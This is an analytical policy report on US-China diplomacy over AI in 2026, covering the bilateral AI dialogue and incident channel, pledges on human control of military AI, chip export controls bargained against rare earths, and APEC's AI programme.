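Trump played down the subject before the visit. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reported that he expected super intelligence to be a major subject of the talks but wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that he claimed in a social media post that China had the same position. Xi, however, said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good and to keep its development "always under human control". *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reported that, according to the Chinese readout of the talks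 on 24 September, Xi also told Trump that they could continue an AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

The White House published its list of results late on 25 September, and China published its own the next day. The two lists match closely on AI. The American fact sheet announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", as quoted by Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), describes the dialogue's purpose in the same words, except that it uses "AI" instead of "SI". Both lists also announce a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Negotiators had evidently agreed on the wording together, as Biden's and Xi's staff had done with the nuclear sentence at Lima. The two governments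 again published separate lists and no joint statement.

Neither list defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Some had compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. According to Stan, the American side had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security at talks in New York shortly before the summit. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify, because it hit one company and a government might prefer to call it a crime.

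The two governments also gave conflicting accounts of the dialogue's purpose. Kratsios wrote on X that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and he rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Three days after Xi left Washington, Guo Jiakun called the talks "an important pathway for global AI for good and for all" and said that the United Nations should have a central role in governing the technology, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported. Beijing wants the dialogue to lead to global governance of AI, while Washington agreed to it on the understanding that it would not. This need not stop officials from exchanging warnings, since they can warn each other about a rogue agent without agreeing on the UN's role.

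Bessent's account of the agenda is more concrete than either list. After the summit he said the talks could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber or biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. In November he told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That exchange would be the most useful part of the talks for anyone worried about the safety of the models themselves, but it is also the part most at odds with Trump's refusal to open up American AI to China.

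### The military memorandum

The Chinese list includes a promise that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News reported that both governments had agreed to speed up work on the subject. The promise appears outside the eight numbered results, in a closing sentence about the militaries that also mentions their search for the remains of missing American servicemen but does not mention AI.

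The memorandum could still matter for AI incidents. If an autonomous ship or aircraft did something its commanders had not ordered, the other side would want to hear that from an officer within minutes, and a civilian channel through the Treasury would be poorly suited to that. Beijing suspended the yearly review of the 2014 notification memorandum in 2022 over Taiwan, so the value of a new memorandum would depend on whether the contacts under it continued during a dispute.

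### A dialogue with two names

The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Trump posted only that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. On 26 September the Chinese foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the matter and "seek consensus", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, which implies that China had not yet agreed to the name. Xinhua's list used "AI" throughout, and Guo continued to refer to an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue".

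The name has no practical effect, but the episode helps in judging how reliable American accounts are. The White House announced that Xi had agreed on this point, and Beijing politely declined to confirm it, though it could easily have done so.

### Has the dialogue met?

Both lists call the November talks the "next exchange", which implies an earlier one. This was most likely the meeting in New York on Sunday 20 September, where He Lifeng, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, held economic talks. Xinhua's short report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), ends by noting that they "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". Berkowitz reports that Bessent focused on creating the incident channel that weekend.

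This was probably the mid-September session that Chen's sources had expected to be separate. If so, the two sides discussed AI alongside tariffs instead of in its own meeting. This is an inference from the dates, and it does not fit Yeni Şafak's report, citing the American administration, that the November talks were "inaugural". Xi's offer to "continue" a dialogue could also refer to the Geneva meeting under Biden.

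It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Bessent said that month that the two governments had established a dialogue, but that he expected them to share testing methods and they were still setting up the incident channel. On 19 November, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the two sides would settle the details of the channel in the coming days. Bessent and He had held a video call earlier in November, but it reportedly covered trade and rare earths. The Geneva talks are a reason for caution, because in 2024 both governments also said they wanted another round and never held it.

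### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent described the military agreement on 20 November, the day after the presidents met, and called it one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. The Straits Times quotes him giving three versions of it in the same interview:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
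- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These would be different rules. Suppose a general orders an offensive, and AI-controlled drones choose and attack several hundred targets without human approval. The launch rule allows this, because a person started the operation. The rule about "any military decisions" forbids it, because the drones chose the targets. Under the rule about "major military actions", whether this is allowed depends on whether each strike counts separately or the whole offensive counts as one action.

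All three versions also require only that a person be "involved". The Lima sentence requires human "control", though only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is involved in the decision, but few people would say the officer controls it.

The Chinese account is much more general. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, as quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xinhua did not report that Trump accepted this. Xi had said nearly the same thing in Washington two months earlier, so the Chinese side may have regarded it as a restatement of a standing position rather than a new promise.

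No written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. How far to trust Bessent's account depends partly on whether earlier spoken claims proved accurate. His own record on AI is good. He said in May that the two countries would start talking about it, and Beijing confirmed this within a week. Other American claims about Xi's private words have been disputed. Besides the dispute over the name, Beijing publicly denied Trump's August 2025 claim that Xi had promised him not to move against Taiwan while Trump was president, as General reported.

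Xi and Trump most likely discussed human control, with neither objecting to the principle. Xinhua's report supports both points. Xi is less likely to have accepted a specific rule about launching military operations, because China's army would then have had to decide what counted as "major", and Beijing would have had some reason to publicise a restriction it wanted the Americans to keep.

At a White House briefing on the same day as Bessent's interview, Trump said that Xi also liked the term "super intelligence", but added that the "problem is, it may be too super." He and Xi had therefore agreed that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report. Bessent described an existing agreement, whereas Trump described something the two leaders would do later. Trump did not say what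 the guardrails would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply in the two countries. They could be the military rule under another name, or something broader that covers civilian models.

The announcement was a change for Trump, who had long argued that regulation would help China to overtake American companies. The day before, he had rejected global AI rules at the APEC summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two positions are compatible if the guardrails are a private arrangement between two governments with no international body behind them, as the phrase "the two of us" suggests.

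Trump also had domestic reasons to announce something. A run of technology outages had led him to replace the White House cyber director, and voters of both parties had shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited building of data centres. A vague promise of guardrails responds to these worries without committing him to much. The promise may still be sincere, but the announcement is weak evidence of how far the negotiations had got.

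Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, supported the principle and thought the definition was the important part. He told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents can. He said commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price".

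Wu Xinbo of Fudan University made a similar point about the relationship in general, telling Global Times that the presidents had already reached consensus on a range of issues in Beijing and Washington and that working teams now had to put it into practice. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization said the new American chip rules were a source of friction that the two sides had to manage. KJZZ concluded that the trip had produced agreements to keep talking but few concrete changes.

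### The declaration with Putin

On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin in the three leaders' first summit. They issued a joint statement, which has more authority than anything either government published about AI that day. The full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The leaders committed to reforming the United Nations, planned to increase supplies of refined fuel, warned the International Criminal Court against abusing its jurisdiction, and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war must never be fought. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

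The declaration does not mention AI. It also omits the Lima sentence on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, although the fourth point would have been a natural place for it. The drafters gave no public explanation. Russia may have objected, since by Jake Sullivan's account it had resisted such language before, or perhaps nobody proposed it. The text is short, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) called it symbolic. Putin said that it set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

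The promised nuclear dialogue could cover AI later and bring Russia into the Lima understanding, as Sun Chenghao had suggested in May. The United States, China and Russia hold at least 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons. But Reuters noted that the leaders set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks.

### Expectations for Miami

Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit near Miami on 14–15 December. According to the Chinese list from September, both leaders "intend to attend each other's meetings", and Trump said in early December that Xi would come. The prospect of the Miami meeting had already lowered expectations for the Shenzhen one, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails 'great' ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*, since either leader could hold back whatever was not ready for another meeting within a month.

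Several pieces of work on AI were unfinished when the leaders left Shenzhen. The details of the incident channel were not settled, the joint guardrails had no content or date, and the armed forces had promised a memorandum but set no deadline. Any of these could be ready to announce in Miami. If both governments' accounts included a sentence on human involvement in military decisions, Beijing would have publicly endorsed what Bessent reported.

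Trade disputes may crowd out the work on AI. The trade truce that Trump and Xi made in Busan and extended in September expires on 10 January 2027, less than four weeks after the Miami summit. Beijing has warned of countermeasures over the new chip rules, and Washington complains that Chinese rare earths are arriving too slowly. Bessent and He Lifeng, who would have to finish the work on AI, are also responsible for negotiating the truce.

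## Are chips, rare earths and AI safety traded against each other?

Donald Trump has bargained with Xi Jinping over American export controls since 2018, mostly in return for farm purchases and minerals. The same officials now negotiate AI safety alongside trade, but neither government has published a deal that exchanged a promise on AI for a chip licence.

### ZTE and Huawei

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, pleaded guilty in 2017 to shipping American technology to Iran in breach of US sanctions. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department found that the company had lied about disciplining the staff responsible, and barred American firms from supplying it for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips and stopped its main operations within a month.

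Trump stepped in after Xi asked him to look at the case. On 13 May he tweeted that he and Xi were working to get ZTE back into business, and that he had told the Commerce Department to see to it. The next day he linked the case to the trade deal under negotiation. American newspapers reported that Beijing might drop tariffs on farm goods in return. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE had paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board.

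It is hard to identify what Trump received in return. Washington's first tariffs of the trade war took effect a week before the ban ended, and Beijing immediately retaliated with tariffs on soybeans and other goods. Later that month the American chipmaker Qualcomm abandoned its purchase of the Dutch company NXP because Chinese regulators had not approved it. The Senate had voted in June to restore the penalties on ZTE as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators from the two chambers dropped that clause. The final law instead barred federal agencies from buying ZTE and Huawei equipment.

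In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply with American technology. At the Osaka G20 on 29 June, Trump agreed to hold off on tariffs on roughly $300 billion of Chinese goods and said American companies could sell to Huawei again where this raised no great national security problem. In exchange he expected large Chinese purchases of American farm goods and a return to trade talks, which had collapsed in May.

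Marco Rubio, then a senator, warned that Congress would restore any restrictions Trump lifted. Congress did not need to, because the Commerce Department soon kept Huawei on the list and said it would license only sales that posed no threat to national security. On 1 August Trump announced the tariffs he had postponed, complaining that China had not bought the farm goods. The department added 46 more Huawei affiliates to the list that month, and in 2020 it extended the controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology.

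ZTE kept its relief because the Commerce Department had signed a settlement and ended a specific order. Huawei's relief rested on a remark at a press conference, which officials then interpreted as narrowly as they could.

### What the two sides exchanged at Busan

The trade at Busan on 30 October 2025 was more balanced, because by then China had export controls of its own that hurt.

The American half was the Affiliates Rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had issued on 29 September. Until then a listed company could often keep buying through a subsidiary, which was legally a separate firm. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) explains that the rule applied the owners' restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. Stakes were added together, so if one listed company held 30 percent of a Malaysian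 distributor and another held 25 percent, the distributor came under the stricter of the two owners' restrictions. An exporter who knew of a listed shareholder but not the size of its stake had to find out or apply for a licence.

China's half concerned rare earths, metals needed for the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and disk drives. Beijing had required export licences for some of them since April 2025, and on 9 October it widened the controls sharply. A foreign manufacturer would have needed Chinese permission to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of its value. Beijing would have reviewed applications case by case if they involved the most advanced chips or AI with potential military uses. According to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026), Beijing also added controls on industrial diamonds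 and lithium battery technology.

Each government suspended its new rule for a year. The Chinese commerce ministry listed both suspensions in a document it published after the summit, according to a Financial Times report carried by the Greek site Euro2day. In the same package, the two governments paused port fees on each other's ships, and the United States cut a tariff linked to fentanyl from 20 to 10 percent. *What the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing delivered for business* (Terzer, 2026) contrasts this itemised list with the vaguer results of Trump's visit to Beijing the following May.

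Both presidents gave up measures that were less than five weeks old. Washington's 2022 limits on advanced chips stayed, and so did China's April licensing system, though the White House said that Beijing would issue general licences that in effect removed it. The exchange therefore mostly returned the two countries to their positions in early September. Unfortunately, it also gave both governments a reason to issue harsh rules when they expect to bargain, so that they can later suspend them.

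### The truce since Busan

The suspensions were due to end on 10 November 2026. On 23 September, as Xi was arriving in Washington, Scott Bessent announced an extension to 10 January 2027. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, had discussed whether they could make what Bessent called "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things" (ChinaTechNews, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026), but they had not yet reached one.

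Formal notices followed only in November. On the 7th, DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reported that BIS had extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule. On the 9th, the Chinese commerce ministry extended the pause on its October controls. Late that month, according to Mint's *why firms may not reverse their costly supply-chain moves* (2026), Beijing also extended until 27 January a separate pause on restricting gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that chipmakers and other manufacturers use.

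Neither side has repealed its controls. If the January dates pass without a new agreement, both sets of controls return, so each short extension gives both governments another chance to make demands. They are already tracking each other's commitments. Bessent said in September that China was meeting its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm goods. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026) reported that in November the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, pressed He on rare earths and other minerals, while the Chinese side complained of American restrictions.

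### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to be weak enough to sell in China under the 2023 American export rules. In April 2025 Washington stopped those sales anyway by requiring licences. Three months later it reversed itself, and two cabinet members described the reversal as part of a trade. Bessent called the H20 a negotiating chip that the United States had used in talks with China that spring and summer. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had put it into the trade deal with the magnets. These are the closest statements on record to an admission that Washington exchanged AI hardware for rare earths.

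Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, citing security worries. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds, and he wrote that Xi had responded positively. By May 2026, according to Terzer, Washington had reportedly cleared sales to a group of Chinese firms, but Nvidia had delivered nothing because the buyers had paused their orders on guidance from Beijing.

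The Chinese government has since let a few technology companies buy capped quantities of the H200, The Korea Times reported in *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Nvidia took a $400 million charge for unsold stock. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, to hold nearly 80 percent of the country's AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share falls from 34 to 21 percent. Bessent cited a "paucity of orders" on 20 November and thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Chinese suppliers could dominate their home market even if they are that far behind, since Beijing may accept worse chips now to build an industry that Washington cannot cut off.

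A concession has little bargaining value if the side receiving it rations it. Beijing would presumably value Nvidia's newest processors more, but those remain barred. Bessent's descriptions of the ceiling have varied. The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026) quotes him as saying on 13 November that Trump wanted China to receive nothing above the H100, but a week later he named the H200. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because the two chips have the same processing score under American export rules and the H200's advantage is mainly in memory.

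### The November rule on overseas data centres

A Chinese company that cannot buy a top Nvidia chip can rent one in another country. When the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model nearly as good as its American rivals, a White House official accused the company of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand, according to The Business Times' *The tough AI questions looming over the Trump-Xi summit*. China's government has disputed the allegations. Renting itself had been hard to police because BIS used to advise that selling computing power was not an export.

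On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule against the practice. It works as follows:

- **The threshold.** A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the amount as about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Developers train the largest models on tens of thousands.
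- **Linked sites.** Computing power at connected data centres counts together, so a customer cannot stay under the limit by spreading its work across several buildings.
- **Later changes.** If a data centre takes on such a customer after its chips have arrived, it must then seek permission, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.
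- **Five countries.** Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences whoever the customer is, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the sale.

The rule stops short of a ban, since BIS will judge applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). It may also be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had campaigned for a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. The House had passed the bill, but the Senate had not.

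Events in Washington explain the timing of the BIS rule better than any message to Beijing does, although the timing looked provocative. Trump left for Asia on the day BIS released the rule, and it took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The quarrel in Washington

Those events began with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia computing power to Chinese firms and that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed has said there is "no evidence" of such exports. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on 12 November amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The next day Bessent complained on television that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and Greer's office had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the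 Entity List, but that Commerce "has the pen".

*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) had already reported that Trump approved action three times while Lutnick held it up. The approvals came in May, in August and on 5 November, according to the Hindustan Times summary, *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders*. On the last occasion, Lutnick warned in the Oval Office that tighter restrictions could start a trade war. A Commerce spokesperson denied a reported confrontation between Bessent and Lutnick.

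Trump more or less accepted the explanation. He said that one of the two secretaries wanted friendly relations with Beijing and the other a "blow-up", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*, and he suggested that Lutnick had delayed to prevent a rupture. If so, Beijing received a concession on chips without asking for it or giving anything in return. Another possible reason for the delay is that prosecutors sometimes prefer other agencies to wait. The Commerce and Justice departments said in a joint statement that they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and that Justice had taken over with a criminal inquiry, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

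When the data-centre rule came out, BIS (2026) took the unusual step of disclaiming it, announcing that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

There is a serious argument for bargaining over chip controls. American carmakers and weapons manufacturers cannot quickly replace Chinese rare earths, so a new chip rule that provokes Beijing into cutting them off may do more damage than letting China have the chips. Nvidia has also long argued that selling second-tier processors to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology and funds research in the United States.

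Opponents of such trades argue that a security control loses its purpose if China can get it suspended by buying soybeans. They add that a successful exchange encourages China to restrict another mineral to gain leverage for the next one. Washington also asks the Netherlands and Japan to forgo sales of chipmaking machines to China on security grounds, which is awkward if it trades exemptions from its own controls for concessions.

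Members of Congress from both parties are trying to limit the president's discretion over chip export controls. Senate bills would let Congress review licences for advanced chips, make the Commerce Department track where chips end up, and press allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. The last of these, the MATCH Act, is now part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. If Congress wrote such controls into law, a president would have less to offer at a summit.

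The administration says it already keeps the two separate. Greer told CNBC in September that the US had taken "off the table" all the export controls "that are national security issues". It is unclear from this which controls count as such. BIS justified the Affiliates Rule as a way to stop restricted companies from using their subsidiaries to evade the Entity List, but Trump still suspended it in exchange for rare earths.

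### Beijing's case against the controls

Chinese officials argue that the restrictions are the obstacle to cooperation. The day after BIS released the November rule, the commerce ministry said the rule departed from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state" and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reported that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion that interfered in China's trade with third countries. The commerce ministry had protested in similar terms in June, after a smaller tightening of the restrictions.

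Beijing's suspicion that talk of safety serves to preserve an American lead has some basis, since some Americans argue for both. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development and said that this would need China's cooperation. In the same essay he urged Washington to keep its restrictions on chips for China, according to The New Indian Express' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*. From Beijing's viewpoint, he was proposing that both countries slow down while only China faced chip restrictions. China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering", and Beijing has accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in AI.

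American officials would reply that the controls keep computing power from China's armed forces, and that a state can want fewer accidents without wanting to equip a rival. Beijing somewhat weakened its own argument in September, when it agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel with nearly all the chip restrictions in place. The controls evidently do not block all cooperation, but they may still block deeper kinds, such as exchanging methods for testing unreleased models, which would require each side to believe that the other was not collecting intelligence.

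### Is AI safety part of the bargain?

Accounts differ on whether governments keep AI safety separate from trade. In his speech of 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent presented the AI dialogue, the tariff cuts and the farm purchases as parts of one relationship. Those who see AI safety as separate usually cite his remark after Shenzhen that the pledge to keep humans involved in military operations had "nothing to do with competition". However, he was talking about the race for AI supremacy and did not mention tariffs or minerals.

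In the second account, each side uses safety talks to win or resist concessions on chips. The strongest evidence for this is the Geneva meeting of May 2024, where, according to former Biden officials, the Chinese delegation tied progress on AI safety to the removal of American export controls. Washington refused, and the talks never resumed.

A comparison of dates gives mixed support to both.

| Date | Chips and minerals | AI safety |
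|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Washington refuses to discuss its controls | Geneva talks, with no second round |
| July 2025 | Washington allows the H20 again and links it to rare earths | No official talks |
| October 2025 | Both sides suspend new controls for a year | No agreement |
| May 2026 | H200 sales cleared but undelivered | Officials say that talks will begin |
| September 2026 | Truce extended to January, older chip controls unchanged | Dialogue and incident channel |
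| November 2026 | New American rule, Chinese threat of countermeasures | Bessent reports a pledge on military AI |

Concessions on chips have mostly not coincided with promises on AI safety, which suggests that the two governments are not exchanging one for the other. Washington reopened sales of the H20 in July 2025 and of the H200 that December, when the two countries had no AI talks, and the Shenzhen pledge came in the same week as a new restriction.

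The official record of the September summit also supports this. Export controls were not on the agenda when the delegations discussed AI in New York, Greer said in The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*, and neither government mentioned them in its list of results. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, found the omission strange because Xi had regularly complained to Joe Biden about the controls. Chan attributes it to Beijing's greater confidence in its own chip industry. If China needs American processors less, it has less reason to make safety talks conditional on getting them.

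Silence is weak evidence, though. In a South China Morning Post article reprinted by The Korea Times, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said neither government would admit to progress on chips because its critics at home would call it a concession. He thought Beijing had probably sought private assurances in September that no new controls were coming. China's November complaint about a broken consensus would fit that, as would his view that Beijing regards any new control as a violation of the Busan agreement. If Beijing did receive such an assurance, it lasted less than two months.

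The subjects also share negotiators. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that the New York meetings would cover AI, trade and rare earths together, with a flexible agenda. Bessent and He can therefore let goodwill on one subject affect another without writing anything down. Avcioglu (2026), in *US can hold AI talks with China*, quoted Bessent as saying in May that Washington could discuss AI with China only because the United States was ahead. The administration relies on chip controls to stay ahead, so by his logic, loosening them in exchange for a safety agreement would remove the reason for holding the talks.

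AI safety is most plausibly linked to chips and minerals only loosely. The two governments openly bargain over chips and minerals together, at least where the newest controls are concerned, and the truce over them creates enough calm to discuss AI. The AI talks depend on that truce, but nobody has yet shown that either government agreed to it in exchange for the talks.

Beijing's reaction to the November rule is the best test so far. It did not cancel the Shenzhen meeting, and about ten days later it extended the pause on gallium and germanium despite its threats. A harder test may come soon, because Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December and could include the MATCH Act. Triolo expects Beijing to answer new controls with restrictions on rare earths. If Beijing also suspended the AI dialogue, as it did military talks over Taiwan in 2022, it would be hard to argue that the issues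 are separate.

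## What has APEC done about AI?

APEC's leaders adopted a five-year programme on AI at Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025. The United States and China both agreed to it, but it leaves out the subjects that Trump and Xi bargain over, such as chips, military AI and warnings about incidents. A year later China, as host, proposed a text that would have dealt with unsafe AI development. The leaders instead praised the existing programme and otherwise mostly avoided the word "AI".

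### The AI Initiative

The best-known AI results of the APEC weeks in San Francisco in 2023 and Lima in 2024 came from Joe Biden's own meetings with Xi. At Gyeongju the 21 members agreed on something as a group, the *APEC Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiative (2026-2030)*. The leaders listed earlier APEC work that it builds on, including a roadmap for the digital economy and efforts to bring people into the formal sector, but no earlier programme on AI. They set three aims:

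- **Growth:** to advance AI innovation and promote "secure, accessible and reliable AI ecosystems for all".
- **Participation:** to help every member take part in the change, through cooperation and training.
- **Infrastructure:** to encourage investment in resilient infrastructure for AI and the use of energy-efficient technology.

The wording that follows is mild and commits no government to act. The leaders "encourage" each member to review how ready it is for AI and what effects AI is having, and they "promote" exchanges of policies and good practice. They call both the reviews and the exchanges voluntary. Elsewhere they "support" efforts to raise AI literacy in companies, "facilitate" talks between governments and investors, and "explore" cross-border partnerships.

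In the document, the leaders also "acknowledge" the decision by South Korea, the host, to set up an Asia-Pacific AI Center to train people and share information. They specify that South Korea will pay for the center and run it, so the other members have no obligations to it.

The firmest part of the Initiative is its review process. Two committees of officials, the Digital Economy Steering Group and the Telecommunications and Information Working Group, will review progress at their joint meeting every year and conduct a final review in 2030. The steering group will also cover the Initiative in its yearly report to senior officials. But the leaders set no targets, so the committees can only collect accounts of what each member chose to do, with no agreed standard for judging whether it did enough.

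The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the Initiative. The closest the leaders come is to mention "challenges in the rapidly evolving digital landscape" and say they want to make AI more secure, trustworthy and reliable. They do not mention armed forces, AI that could help someone make a biological weapon, or systems that escape their developers' control. They discuss power grids and data centres at some length, but not the processors that data centres use, which Beijing wants and Washington restricts.

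These omissions probably made the agreement possible. The leaders avoided the dispute between Washington and Beijing over global rules by "acknowledging member economies' different approaches to their respective AI policies", which requires neither government to change anything. The final document does not show which subjects members proposed but failed to get included. Some of the omitted subjects may never have come up, since APEC is a forum on trade and growth and its officials would not normally discuss nuclear command.

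Leaders at the same summit handled a trade dispute in the same way. Manila Bulletin (2025) reported that their Gyeongju declaration dropped a reference to a WTO-centred "rules-based multilateral trading system" that had been in every APEC declaration since 2021. AI was less contentious. Apart from the Initiative, the leaders noted that AI and digital technologies were "fostering creativity" in the cultural industries.

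### China's year as host

AI was already on China's agenda when it took over as APEC chair. Scoop's *China Unveils APEC 2026 Theme And Priorities In Shenzhen* reports that China's deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, asked APEC at a meeting of senior officials in Shenzhen in December 2025 to cooperate more closely on frontier technologies and make technical standards compatible. He placed AI under "innovation", one of the three priorities for 2026. National Center for APEC (2025), an American business group, noted that the hosts also took delegates to visit the drone maker DJI and the internet company Tencent.

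As APEC host, China held more than 300 meetings and events in 16 cities during the year, the chair of the senior officials' meetings, Chen Xu, told reporters, according to UDN's *中美科技競爭 陸APEC高官會主席：AI不應成為特定國家獨有* (2026). China chose the subjects, provided the chairs and drafted proposals, but it could not decide what the other 20 members would sign.

APEC's digital ministers met in Chengdu on 23 July, in a meeting chaired by China's industry minister, Li Lecheng. In their Chengdu Statement (APEC, 2026), they went a little further on risks than the leaders had at Gyeongju. They "acknowledge" risks that include "the deliberate misuse of AI and other emerging technologies". They use stronger language about online scams, over which they "express deep concern". They call on members to exchange information and promote innovation that addresses these risks.

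Beijing also won a paragraph on open-source AI models, which anyone can download and adapt. Xi has promoted them abroad as an alternative to closed American systems. The ministers "note the important role of trusted open-source approaches" and encourage support for projects with strong security. To protect the companies that own the technology, open-source work has to respect intellectual property, and members should share AI knowledge and technology voluntarily and "on mutually acceptable terms".

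A High-Level Forum on AI followed in Chengdu the next day. Ministers and officials attended along with business leaders and researchers. According to APEC (2026), the forum's own statement encourages cooperation in four areas:

- secure development and deployment of AI
- responsible adoption
- a good environment for innovation
- broad participation in the benefits

"Secure development" is the part closest to the safety concerns that Trump's and Xi's officials discuss. But the forum reflects the views of the people who attended, and APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026) reports that they thought the next challenge was "no longer developing more powerful models" but putting the technology to practical use. Zhuang Rongwen, head of China's internet regulator, opened the event by calling for AI that is open, safe and centred on people.

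The Digital Economy Steering Group is to follow up on the forum by organising further policy dialogues on new AI issues, according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a project of a Mexican university.

### The proposal that shrank

China made its main attempt on 16 November, when it proposed a leaders' statement on the digital economy, AI and human well-being at the last senior officials' meeting before the summit. The proposal combined safe and trusted AI development with wider use of AI in health care, education and energy, according to EconoTimes' *China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026). The Egyptian news site Elbalad, reporting APEC's announcement, added that the proposal called for action against the risks of unsafe AI development.

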